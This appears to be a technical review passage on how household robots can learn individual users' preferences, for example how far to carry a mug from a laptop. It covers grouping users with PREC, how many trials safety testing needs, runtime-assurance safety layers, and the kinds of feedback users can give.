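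Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used meta-learning to train a reward function for a robot's movements on ten earlier tasks, then adapted it to new ones, such as closing a window. Their method generally worked as well as a standard method that had 20 times as many preference labels. In a reaching task on a real arm, the adapted robot stopped about 6 centimeters from its target, compared with 10 to 13 for the standard method given equally few labels. Each time new labels came in, the method went back to the reward function learned from the earlier tasks and refitted it to all the labels so far, which worked better than continuing from the latest estimate.

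Hejna and Sadigh's robot reused data from other tasks, not from other users, so the study doesn't show that the same approach can handle users who disagree. It does show a possible drawback of reusing earlier data. When real people gave the feedback, the robot trained with the standard method made unexpected progress at closing a door, probably because it could slam its arm into the door. The adapted robot had learned from earlier tasks to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh treat this as an example of earlier data restricting the reward function too much, although grasping the handle is probably the better choice in a home.

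In *Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data*, Chen (2023) studied how people differ in the way they prepare food. Seventeen people aged 19 to 82 each made five salads and five peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Chen sorted the salads into five groups by the order of the steps, such as whether the dressing was made last or alongside the vegetables, and trained models to predict the next step.

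| Model | Simulated salads | Real salads |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 72.3% | 80.8% |
| Mixture of experts (a separate model for each group) | 77.3% | 94.9% |
| Meta-learning | 62.7% | 68.3% |

The meta-learning model had a harder test because it trained on three of the five groups and had to predict the other two. It also used a simpler network. Chen thinks the test method explains the low score and suggests giving the model one example from each person instead. Still, the result is a warning for any manufacturer whose data leave out a kind of user. A model that learned to adapt to able-bodied people may adapt badly to somebody who has trouble reaching.

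Ten of the 17 people made all five salads the same way. For three people, the first salad belonged to a different group from the one they made most often, so a robot that inferred a habit from one observation would have misjudged them. Altogether, 12 of the 85 salads differed from the kind that person made most often. Some of these people may have been getting used to an unfamiliar kitchen or trying something different, and a robot should not count either as a mistake. No robot acted on the predictions, so the study did not test whether they would make a robot's help more welcome.

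### From text to mugs

The table lists what each of these studies tested.

| Work | Tested on | Whose preferences | Did a robot act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated robots and text | Simulated users | In simulation |
| Cai and colleagues | Text | Real people | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Text | Synthetic users, then 50 people | No |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Simulated and real arms | Mostly formulas, some people | Yes |
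| Chen | Videos of cooking | 17 people | No |
| *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* | Toys and groceries | Over 1,200 people | Yes |

Only the 2015 study used both a real robot and the differing preferences of many real people, and those preferences were about where things belong, not how the robot moves. Almost all the evidence that a model can learn to adapt to new people from a few labels comes from studies using text.

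Some of this may not apply to robots. The text methods start with a model that already captures much of what people like in a reply. Cai and colleagues built their base functions on a reward model that others had trained on people's preferences. A robot manufacturer would first have to build a similar model for tasks such as carrying a mug.

It would also have far fewer users at first. With four corrections from each of 20 homes, it could estimate the average distance to within about 3 centimeters, but its estimate of how much users differ could easily be anywhere from 6 to 13 centimeters. For the same user, whose four corrections average 10 centimeters, the robot would keep a distance of about 25 centimeters if that estimate were 6 and about 18 if it were 13.

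Accurate predictions don't guarantee good behavior either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a known gap between how accurately a reward model ranks pairs of replies and how well the resulting policy performs. Cai and colleagues measured only ranking accuracy and trained no policy. The gap could be larger for a robot, because its planner may choose a route unlike any that users have judged.

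Finally, a distance, unlike a sentence, can have different effects in different homes. A distance of 30 centimeters may put a mug out of reach on a wide desk and on the edge of a narrow one. Some of the differences between users' corrections therefore come from their furniture, and a robot that borrows the average distance will be using a number that partly reflects other households' desks. It would do better to borrow what people have in common, such as wanting the mug within comfortable reach, and measure the user's own desk and reach.

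## Choosing between one policy, a few policies and one per user

A manufacturer with data from many homes can train one policy for everybody, a few policies for groups of similar users, or a separate policy for each user. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) calls these the global, group and individual levels of personalization. Finer divisions can fit people better, but they leave fewer labels for each policy and more policies to test.

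One neural network can act as many policies. Variational preference learning trains a single network, but that network can behave differently for each user, so a tester who has watched it carry a mug for one user doesn't know how it will carry one for the next.

### The best case for each option

One policy works well if people mostly want the same thing, or if the robot can see what makes their homes different. *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026) studied where Amazon's home robot Astro should wait between tasks. The 84 participants, who worked for a technology company and had lived with the robot for at least two weeks, marked good and bad parking areas on plans of their homes. A single model learned to rate any spot from the walls and furniture within a 3.2-meter square around it.

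If a good spot counts as 1, an unmarked one as 0.5 and a bad one as 0, the model's choices averaged 0.565. A random spot in each room would have averaged about 0.34. The best available spots averaged only 0.65, because some rooms had no good ones. Perfect knowledge of each user could therefore have raised the model's average by at most 0.085.

The shared model cannot distinguish a place users disagree about from one nobody minds. If half of all users would call a place good and half would call it bad, the model gives it a score of 0.5, the same as a neutral place. Some participants wanted Astro against a wall, while others wanted it in the open where they could see it. Bryant and colleagues could not tell whether such differences came from the people or from something about their homes that the maps left out.

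A separate policy makes most sense for a user who wants something unusual and gives a lot of feedback. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) shows that a model trained on one user's data does well when there is plenty of it, but there often isn't. A phone keyboard collects hundreds of examples per user for a model whose complexity is in the millions. But a single distance takes only a few corrections to learn, so the same robot could sensibly learn its clearance from the laptop separately for each user and share everything else across users.

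*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) argues for grouping users as a compromise, because a reward model for each user is impractical and a single one for everybody fits badly. Pooling labels from people who agree lets random errors cancel without averaging away what the group needs. Finding the groups is difficult. Designers can sort users by the labels they give. They often sort by profile instead, such as age or gender, but age is a poor guide to who has a bad shoulder.

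### How PREC forms groups

Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC) is the 2026 grouping method that did better than per-user methods when labels were few and noisy. Its developers described an early version in *Toward Deployable Personalization in Robotics*. Each label rates a single trajectory as good or bad, and the method works like this:

1. The developers pool everybody's trajectories and set the labels aside. They train an encoder, a network that turns each situation and action into 128 numbers, so that a second network can predict from those numbers what happens next. They then freeze the encoder. Wrong labels cannot distort it, because it never sees any.
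2. They choose the number of groups and give each group its own reward function, which scores behavior from the encoder's 128 numbers.
3. For each user and group, PREC multiplies the group's share of all users by the probability of that user's labels under the group's reward function. The user joins the group with the highest result.
4. PREC refits each group's reward function to the labels of its members. Everybody else's labels also count, but at 5% of the weight. This is the "leak".
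5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, the developers train one policy for each group.

Suppose 80% of users belong to a group that calls a trip close to the laptop good 10% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that does so 90% of the time. A new user calls such a trip good twice and bad once. Multiplying each group's share of users by the probability of these ratings gives 0.8 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.0072 for the large group and 0.2 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0162 for the small one. The user therefore joins the small group, although the probability that they belong there is only 69%.

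Much like shrinkage, the leak steadies small groups, which might otherwise fit their few labels too closely. But the smaller the group, the more of its weight comes from outsiders. The share is about 17% for a group with 20% of users and 62% for a group with 3%. Outsiders outweigh members in groups with less than about 5% of users. If only 3% of users want the mug to pass nearer the laptop, a manufacturer would have to use a smaller leak or lose most of what makes this group different.

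### What the simulations found

The developers tested PREC on four simulated creatures that run, walk or hop. Each of the 30 users was a formula that gave different weights to three features, such as steady posture, a constant direction and the right speed, and labeled a trajectory good if the weighted score exceeded 0.5. In some runs, they added the kinds of labeling error used in B-Pref, and these errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

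The first test, with 50 labels per user, checked whether PREC grouped similar users together. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and is high when users are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Fit a network to each user, then group | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
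| Fit weights on the true features, then group | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC scored barely higher than the best alternative, and slightly lower on one of the four creatures. With five groups, it scored twice as high, even though the alternative knew which three features mattered. According to the developers, this is because the other methods first estimate each user's wishes from that user's labels alone, then group these unreliable estimates.

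Good groups are only useful if the resulting policies serve people well. To judge this, the developers gave each user's policy a score between 0 and 1 by that user's own standards, then summarized the 30 scores in three ways. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, describe a family of such summaries:

W = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

where x₁ to x_N are the users' scores. At p = 1 this is the average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at minus infinity it is the score of the worst-off user. Suppose a single policy must serve nine users who like a wide route and a tenth who has trouble reaching.

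| Route | Nine users | Tenth user | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The wide route scores best on the average and the middle route scores best on the other two measures, so the designer has to choose a measure before comparing policies. Kim and colleagues suggest computing a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every p, so that people can see who gains and who loses under each policy before choosing one.

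PREC was evaluated on the average, the geometric mean and the average of the worst-off 30%. When the labels were correct, three or five groups beat all the alternatives on every measure, including a single shared policy, separate policies and a version of variational preference learning. These tests used 50 labels per user for two of the creatures and 100 for the others. The advantage mostly persisted with wrong labels.

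The developers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are averages over the four creatures:

| Version | Average user | Worst-off 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full PREC | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| No leak | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary encoder | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary encoder, no leak | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The encoder mattered more to the average user. Most of the improvement for the worst-off users came from one creature, on which their score rose from 0.19 to 0.48. On another creature, they scored only 0.17 even with the full method. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong, because the geometric mean (0.421) is higher than the average of the same scores (0.413), which is impossible.

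The best approach depended on how many labels each user gave. On the hopping creature, one policy per group of users did much better than a single policy or separate policies when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. Separate policies kept improving with more labels, and at 500 per user they had the highest average and geometric mean. The single policy served the worst-off about as well as any other approach when labels were scarce, but it served them much worse as labels increased from 100 to 500 per user, perhaps because it learned conflicting wishes in more detail. A user who labels one trip a day would take seven weeks to provide 50 labels and more than 16 months to provide 500.

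These thresholds may not carry over to homes, because the experiment involved no real users or physical robots. Five groups can easily cover preferences made of three weights, but real users may differ in dozens of ways. Every user's weights also added up to 1, so nobody could have a need twenty times as strong as anyone else's. The developers also had to rebuild the rival methods for this setting. Their version of variational preference learning used a different encoder and single ratings instead of comparisons between trips, so its weaker results are little evidence of how well the original works. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a few groups are a good choice during the first weeks.

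### What it costs to test each policy

PREC's developers give another reason to have few policies, which is that somebody has to check them. Suppose a manufacturer wants to be 95% confident that a policy fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000, where a failure means coffee on the laptop. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

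n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p at 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials in total if one fails. Even a policy that fails only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 3,000, and so of needing more trials.

Roboticists rarely run that many trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical constraints often limit robot manipulation tests to between 10 and 60 trials. After 60 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 4.9%, or 53 failures a year at three mugs a day.

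The table assumes that each trial takes two minutes.

| Policies | Trials | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 5 | 15,000 | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 114 years |

Some bad policies would pass even with 30 million trials. If all 10,000 policies had a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 trips, about 500 would pass by luck.

A single policy saves fewer trials than the table suggests. The formula, known in drug safety as the rule of three, also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If one in ten trials involves a user who has trouble reaching, 3,000 trials include only 300 with such users, and the failure rate for them could be as high as 1%. To establish a limit of 0.1% for each of five kinds of user, the manufacturer needs 15,000 trials whether it has one policy or five. *Physical AI* (2026),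 a survey of robotics, warns that trials on the same desk with the same operator are not independent. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

Simulation reduces the number of real trials needed, but not by enough. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to correct the simulator's errors, which reduced the number of real trials by 20 to 25%. A 25% reduction would still leave 22.5 million of the 30 million real trials.

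### Testing the safety layer once

The manufacturer can avoid most of these trials by separating safety from preferences. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that sit between a controller and its machine and step in when the machine is about to leave its safe range. Engineers design the filter separately from the controller. For the mug, the filter would be the engineered layer that enforces the 15-centimeter limit.

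Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when such a layer is safe regardless of the policy behind it. They require three things:

- The policy can't move the arm except through the layer.
- The layer works out a whole set of safe movements, and the policy may choose only from that set.
- If the policy chooses anything else, a fallback that engineers have verified takes over, such as stopping with the mug held level.

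The chance of breaking the limit is then at most

Γ + Σε + η

where Γ is the chance that the robot is wrong about where things are, Σε is the total chance of errors in working out the safe set, and η is the risk left in the verified design. If a fixed calculation guarantees that the set is safe for every position the laptop might have, Σε is zero. Suppose Γ is 6 in 10,000 per trip and η is 4 in 10,000. The robot then breaks the limit on at most one trip in 1,000, and the manufacturer can replace the policy without repeating the safety argument.

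The second requirement rules out the common shortcut of checking proposed movements one at a time. Suppose a check wrongly approves 5% of unsafe movements, and its errors are independent. A planner that proposes ten unsafe movements in turn has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved, and with 50 proposals the chance is 92%. A user whose wishes conflict with the limit would probably cause many such retries, so personalization could weaken this kind of check even if nobody changes it.

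The layer is also limited by what the camera can distinguish. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of approving an unsafe movement, β is the chance of refusing a safe one, and δ measures how well the robot can tell the two situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Suppose a closed laptop and a tray look so similar that δ is 0.2. A layer that lets the mug pass close to a tray 90% of the time will then let it pass close to a laptop at least 70% of the time, so the robot should keep its distance from both.

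Their results are theorems, not robot experiments, so the manufacturer still has to test the layer. The test should use a policy that steers the robot toward the laptop at every opportunity, because a policy that keeps the robot away from it anyway would hardly test the layer. The personal policies then need only a less strict test of whether users get their coffee where they want it. It takes 59 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that this delivery fails less than one time in 20.

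| Policies | Each tested to 1 in 1,000 | Layer tested to 1 in 1,000, policies to 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,059 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 3,295 |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 593,000 |

The looser trials can take place at home, where 59 deliveries take about 20 days. They are enough only for harms that the layer covers. If engineers forgot about tablets, or if the robot can scald someone while handing over the mug, every policy still needs the strict test.

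### When a user should leave the group

Once a layer makes personal policies affordable, the manufacturer needs a rule for when to use one. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study when a participant with its own data should leave a shared model. If everybody has the same number of observations n, going alone gives a smaller expected error when

n > (variance of the errors) / (variance between users)

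With the variances from the shrinkage example, the threshold is 400 / 100 = 4 corrections. Grouping similar users raises the threshold. If the standard deviation between users within a group is only 5 centimeters, a member should stay on the group's policy for 400 / 25 = 16 corrections.

Donahue and Kleinberg also consider participants who mix their own model with the shared one. If participants use the best weights and have equal amounts of data, the only stable arrangement is for all of them to stay together. A robot can therefore keep blending a user's distance setting with the group average indefinitely. A complete policy is harder to mix, and any mixture is a new policy that needs its own test.

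Their rule assumes that nobody knows how far they are from the average. A robot gradually finds out, and a user whose wishes are far from the group's should leave sooner. But one accidental bump can make a typical user look unusual, so the robot needs evidence from answers that it didn't use to build the personal model. The following rule seems reasonable:

1. The robot trains a personal reward function in the background and continues to use the group's policy.
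2. It waits for ten new answers, spread over several days, on which the two reward functions predict different choices.
3. If the personal one is right at least nine times, the robot shows the user both behaviors on the real desk.
4. If the user picks the personal behavior, the robot switches to it behind the same safety layer, and the 59 deliveries begin.

If both reward functions were equally good, the personal one would pass step 2 about 1% of the time. If the personal one were exactly right and the user made mistakes in 6% of answers, it would pass 88% of the time. Repeating the comparison every month would raise the chance of a false pass to about 12% a year, so the robot should require stronger evidence each time. Step 3 is needed for the user with the misleading clips, because a personal model would predict that user's consistent mistakes very well.

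### People who fit no group

A more basic objection to groups is that some people don't fit any of them. PREC assigns every user to a group, and its probabilities can make a bad match look certain. Suppose a user's ten labels have a probability of one in a million under one group's reward function and one in 100 million under another's, and the two groups are the same size. PREC would assign the user to the first group with 99% probability. But tossing a coin for each label would produce the same ten labels about once in 1,000 tries, so both reward functions predict this user's labels worse than chance.

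Averages can hide such people too. In the example with ten users, the wide route gives the tenth user a score of 0.10, but the average for the worst-off 30% is 0.63 because it includes two people whom the route suits. An assessor should ask for the lowest individual scores and the number of users whose labels no group predicts better than chance.

Adding groups doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people can be unusual in different ways. One person might want the mug on the left because of a bad shoulder, and another because their cat sleeps on the right. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) uses a similarity threshold to decide which users to connect, so a user who isn't similar enough to anyone can be left unconnected. That seems more honest than forcing a match, but the robot then has only that user's labels to learn from.

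The robot should first repeat some questions to rule out users who tap at random. Users who answer consistently could skip the wait for ten new answers and go straight to the comparison on the real desk. If 300 of 10,000 users need their own policy, the manufacturer has to check 305 policies, 300 for individual users and five for groups. Checking them takes about 21,000 trials if they run behind a tested safety layer.

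## Collecting feedback from the user and what studies found

A user who fits no group has to supply most of the evidence about what they want, and other users have to supply some. Giving feedback takes time and patience, so the designer must decide which kinds of feedback the robot should ask for and which questions are worth interrupting the user for.

### Five kinds of feedback

| Kind | Mug example | What it reveals | Cost to the user | How it goes wrong |
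|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks one of two trips | Which is better, but not why or by how much | Watching both trips, often many times over | The trips look alike, or the clips mislead |
| Correction | Pushes the arm away from the laptop | A direction and a rough distance | Effort at the right moment | The push is clumsy, or the robot credits the wrong feature |
| Demonstration | Guides the arm along the whole route | A complete route | The most effort and skill | The user can't physically show what they want |
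| Spoken instruction | "Stay farther from the laptop" | Which feature matters, and in which direction | One sentence | "Farther" could mean 2 cm or 20 |
| Implicit feedback | Moves the laptop before the mug arrives | What the user does unasked | Nothing | The same action can have other causes |

Demonstrations contain the most detail, but users don't intend all of it. If a user with a tremor guides the robot's arm across the desk, the route will be shaky, and a robot that assumes people can demonstrate anything they like will learn to copy the shaking. In *I Know What You Meant* (2020), the robot compares a demonstration only with similar and simpler ones that the person could also have managed. In a user study with three manipulation tasks, a robot that underestimated people's abilities in this way inferred what they wanted from their limited demonstrations. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) also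 point out in *PARAssist* that users may have to perform a task themselves to demonstrate it, which is hard for older adults with limited mobility.

Spoken instructions are easy to give but vague about amounts. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a robot to press "a bit more" than before. Its method arranges the robot's behaviors along a scale on which equal steps change the motion by equal amounts, then has a language model choose the new position. Only the two ends of the scale need labels, such as "gentle" and "firm". On a scale from 15 to 40 centimeters, "a bit farther" might move the mug from 20 to 23, which is a sensible step, but the user may have meant 30.

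Different kinds of feedback can each supply information that the others lack. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a robot that learns from a demonstration first and then asks for comparisons. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which reports the same study, 15 people tried the method with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot as better at the task than one trained on demonstrations alone, and preferred to train it this way, but the study found no evidence that it was easier to use. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question, or 11 minutes in total. A household robot could prepare its questions overnight. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combined the three kinds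 of feedback named in its title, and after only six interactions its robot matched people's intended tasks better on average than the alternatives did.

### How much one answer reveals

A choice between two trips can provide at most one bit of information, and slips reduce that maximum. If the user picks the wrong trip 18% of the time, the maximum is 0.32 bits, and at 6% it is 0.67. Improving the clips can therefore add as much information as doubling the number of questions.

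A correction includes a distance, but it can still provide less information than a comparison if that distance is inaccurate. In the shrinkage example, users' ideal distances vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, so a push with an error of 20 centimeters provides only 0.16 bits about a user's ideal distance. If each centimeter away from the ideal lowers a trip's score by 0.1 points and the user answers with β = 3, a comparison between trips at 20 and 40 centimeters provides about 0.7 bits, as much as six or seven of these pushes. A push with an error of only 5 centimeters would provide 1.2 bits, more than the comparison.

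A remark can provide more than one bit of information because the user chooses what to comment on. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) draw two inferences from each remark. When a user writes "move farther from the stove", the robot infers that a path farther from the stove would be better than the one it showed. It also infers that this change would probably help more than other changes the user could have requested, such as moving faster.

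Ten people tested this with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each person spent 20 rounds typing remarks about single trips and 20 rounds comparing pairs of trips. The remarks led to 23.9% higher scores in the participants' ratings and took 11.3% less time per question. The time saving was modest, even though people watched half as many trips, because typing took up much of the time. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, against one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, against six for remarks. Everyone was instructed to keep the robot away from the pan, so the study tested how well people could convey a given wish along with their own preferred speed. The model could also interpret remarks only about objects that had appeared in its training data.

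### Choosing a question

A robot can calculate in advance how informative a question is likely to be. The usual measure, information gain, is

information = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the robot knew the wish)

Here H is entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term favors questions whose answer the robot can't predict. The second penalizes questions whose answer would still be uncertain even if the robot knew exactly what the user wanted.

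Suppose the robot thinks the user's ideal distance is equally likely to be 20 or 30 centimeters. As before, each centimeter away from the ideal subtracts 0.1 points, and β is 3.

| Trips on offer | Picks the wider trip, ideal 20 cm | Picks the wider trip, ideal 30 cm | H(answer) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 30 cm | 5% | 95% | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| 24 or 26 cm | 35% | 65% | 1.00 bit | 0.06 bits |
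| 15 or 20 cm | 82% | 82% | 0.69 bits | 0 bits |

A robot that asked about whatever it was least sure of would rate the first two questions equally, although the first provides about twelve times as much information. The third is as uninformative as asking whether the user minds spilled coffee.

But even a well-chosen question can be nearly impossible to answer. If the user's ideal is 25 centimeters, the trips at 20 and 30 are equally good, and the user can only guess. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this tends to happen as a robot learns. The robot would learn most from a question whose options score the same under its current estimate. As that estimate approaches the truth, the options also approach a tie for the user. A "no difference" button helps, because in this example the robot can infer from a tie that the ideal lies halfway between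 the two trips.

Information gain has another drawback. When the robot has almost worked out that the user wants 25 centimeters, it may still offer 15 or 35 because these are easy to tell apart. After answering twenty questions, the user still sees trips they dislike and may reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing.

Another approach is to show trips close to the current best guess, move the guess toward the user's favorite and repeat. CMA-ES, a standard search method, works this way. The trips get better, but the options shown together often look alike, which makes people's rankings less reliable. Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their robot draws many candidates around its best guess, groups them into one cluster for each option it will show, and presents the cluster centers. With a guess of 25 centimeters and a standard deviation of 5, three random draws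 might be 23, 25 and 26. The cluster centers would be about 19, 25 and 31, which a person can tell apart, and the middle one is the robot's best guess. People used the method to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to gesture, and they preferred it to the alternatives.

### Separating the context from the preference

Nobody minds an empty mug passing close to a laptop. If the robot learned a separate reward for each level of coffee, it would need a new set of answers every time. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate the two parts. How much a user cares about protecting electronics stays the same, while the amount of coffee determines how much the distance matters. They write the reward as

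R = θ₁·φ′₁ + θ₂·φ′₂ + …

where each weight θ represents the user's priorities and each φ′ is a calibrated feature, a measurement such as clearance that the robot has adjusted for the situation. With an empty mug, 5 and 40 centimeters should have the same calibrated value. With a full one, the values should differ greatly.

To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the user two situations and asks in which one it better respects the distance from the laptop, rather than which one the user prefers. The user can also answer that there is no difference, and from this the robot learns where the context makes the distance irrelevant.

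With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. This excludes preparatory questions. The method and the alternatives each used 100 of these when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. In the one-feature case, if a user then needed 5 preference questions instead of 50, the total would fall from 150 to 105. The reduction grows if the robot reuses the calibrated features for other tasks.

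Twelve people, aged 22 to 65, tested the questions in person in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. They taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on its sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove depending on its heat. After answering 100 questions on each feature, they compared the uncalibrated feature with versions that had learned from the first 25, the first 50 or all 100 answers. They rated every calibrated version above the uncalibrated one, and the 50-answer version above the 25-answer version, but the ratings leveled off between 50 and 100.

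The study shows that people can answer these questions, but it did not compare them with ordinary preference questions, so the tenfold saving has been shown only in simulation. Participants judged pictures of what the model had learned rather than watching a robot carry anything. The situations came in a few fixed levels, which made learning easier. In the simulation with continuous levels, the model failed to learn that distance from the laptop is irrelevant when a cup is empty. With a full cup, it gave low values to nearly all positions and missed the exceptions at the edge of the workspace.

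### Generalizing from one correction

Users will expect a correction to apply beyond the trip on which they made it. Early work on this dealt with tidying. According to Aliasghari and Nejat, TidyBot (2023) used a language model to infer general sorting rules from a few examples of where a person keeps things. If two dirty cups belong in the sink, such a model can guess where a dirty glass goes. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) extended the idea to whether the robot should help at all. Its robot could do a task now, do it later, remind the user or leave the task alone. It described tasks by abstract concepts, such as handling something fragile, so feedback on a few tasks could carry over to new ones. However, the links between objects and concepts were the same for everyone, so a user with an unbreakable mug couldn't teach the robot that the mug isn't fragile.

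In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) tested how well a robot generalizes from a single correction. Twelve people from a university watched a robot arm place an object in a container next to two others, then corrected the placement in two ways. In one, they guided a remote expert with more than 200 hours of practice in moving the arm. In the other, they gave one spoken instruction to a program that recognized fixed commands, such as "Group it with Object 2". The experimenters then rearranged the other objects and let the robot apply the correction by itself.

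People used fewer words with the program. On a scale from 0 to 1, the packing scores after correction were equivalent to within 0.1 for packing compactly and for grouping related objects, but the study could not establish equivalence for protecting a fragile object. After spoken corrections, the grouping score fell when the objects moved, because the robot had stored "group it with Object 2" as a fixed direction and distance from Object 2. If the unrelated object now stands on that side, the robot puts the new object between it and Object 2. A mug robot would make the same mistake if it stored "where I can reach it" as "10 centimeters left of here".

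The scores also have a weakness as measures of personalization. Participants could ask for loose packing, but the compactness score was higher when the triangle between the three objects was smaller, so a robot could lose points for following that request. The researchers, not the participants, decided which object was fragile and which ones belonged together.

### Learning from what people do

Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pass pizza ingredients to a person who assembled the pizza. The robot inferred that the person preferred each action they took to the alternatives. For example, if they put the cheese on before the sauce, they probably wanted the robot to bring the cheese first. People could also press a button to approve or reject what the robot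 had just done. If they didn't press it, the method inferred nothing, so it didn't mistake silence for approval.

In simulation, combining actions and buttons reduced the error in the estimated preferences to 0.15, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. The results were less clear with 21 real people, who made three pizzas each.

| Feedback used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that would conflict with them |
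|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's own actions | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The overall difference in error was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues urge caution. Participants chose their preferences from a prepared set, and three quarters of them were students. The researchers analyzed the data afterward, so nobody worked with a robot that had adapted to them.

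The method assumes that people want the robot to follow the same preferences that guide their own actions. This seems reasonable for the order of ingredients but less so for movement. In a study by Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera, 20 people demonstrated several tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher, and then explored variations in which a robot arm balanced goals such as smoothness differently. An earlier pilot study gave 10 people fewer options. According to the publisher ELSP's summary of *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, participants wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations. A robot that watches its owner carry coffee may therefore learn movements that the owner only tolerates in themselves.

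That study covered short tasks and a single arm. It found that preferences differed between people and between tasks, especially for smoothness, so a user's answers about placing a dish may not help the robot close the dishwasher.

Aliasghari and Nejat instead use the contrast between tasks people do themselves and tasks they ask the robot to do. If a user fetches their own glasses but asks for help with anything heavy, the robot infers that "help me with this" refers to the heavy box. But a user may also do a task alone because they enjoy it or don't know the robot can do it.

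What people browse also reveals something about their preferences. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), 25 people designed the videos, sounds and head movements a small wheeled robot would use to signal, for example, that it had found a lost item. They could answer questions with three options each or search a library and try out whatever looked interesting. A tryout took 9 seconds on average and a question took 27, and people made 73 tryouts but answered 15 questions. The researchers used what people tried and ignored to train a network to describe behaviors by features that matter to people. They then asked 42 other people to rank signals. The new features predicted these people's choices best for videos and sounds, but for head movements a network with random, untrained features did just as well.

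Many of the tryouts had little to do with what the person finally wanted, because people were still finding out what the robot could do. A tryout is weak evidence of that user's taste, but many tryouts from many users can teach the robot which features to ask about. A robot that carries mugs could let a new owner try different routes on the first day without treating any of them as evidence of what they prefer.

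### Accuracy, performance and satisfaction

These studies measured different outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. A dash in the table means the main results for real participants do not include that outcome.

| Study | People | Accuracy of the learned preferences | Task performance | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | — | — | Higher with remarks than with comparisons |
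| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 12 | — | — | Rose until about 50 questions |
| Kotapati and colleagues | 12 | — | Equivalent after correction in two of three tasks | Higher with the voice program in one task |
| Candon and colleagues | 21 | Best with both sources, p = 0.07 | Fewest conflicts with actions alone, in simulated runs | — |
| Dennler and colleagues (2025) | 25, then 42 | Best with the new features, tied for head movements | — | — |

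In the pizza study, estimating preferences from button presses as well as people's actions brought the estimates closer to the true preferences but slightly increased the number of conflicting actions. The increase could easily be due to chance, but more accurate estimates can lead to more conflicts, because an error in a preference weight matters only if it changes what the robot does.

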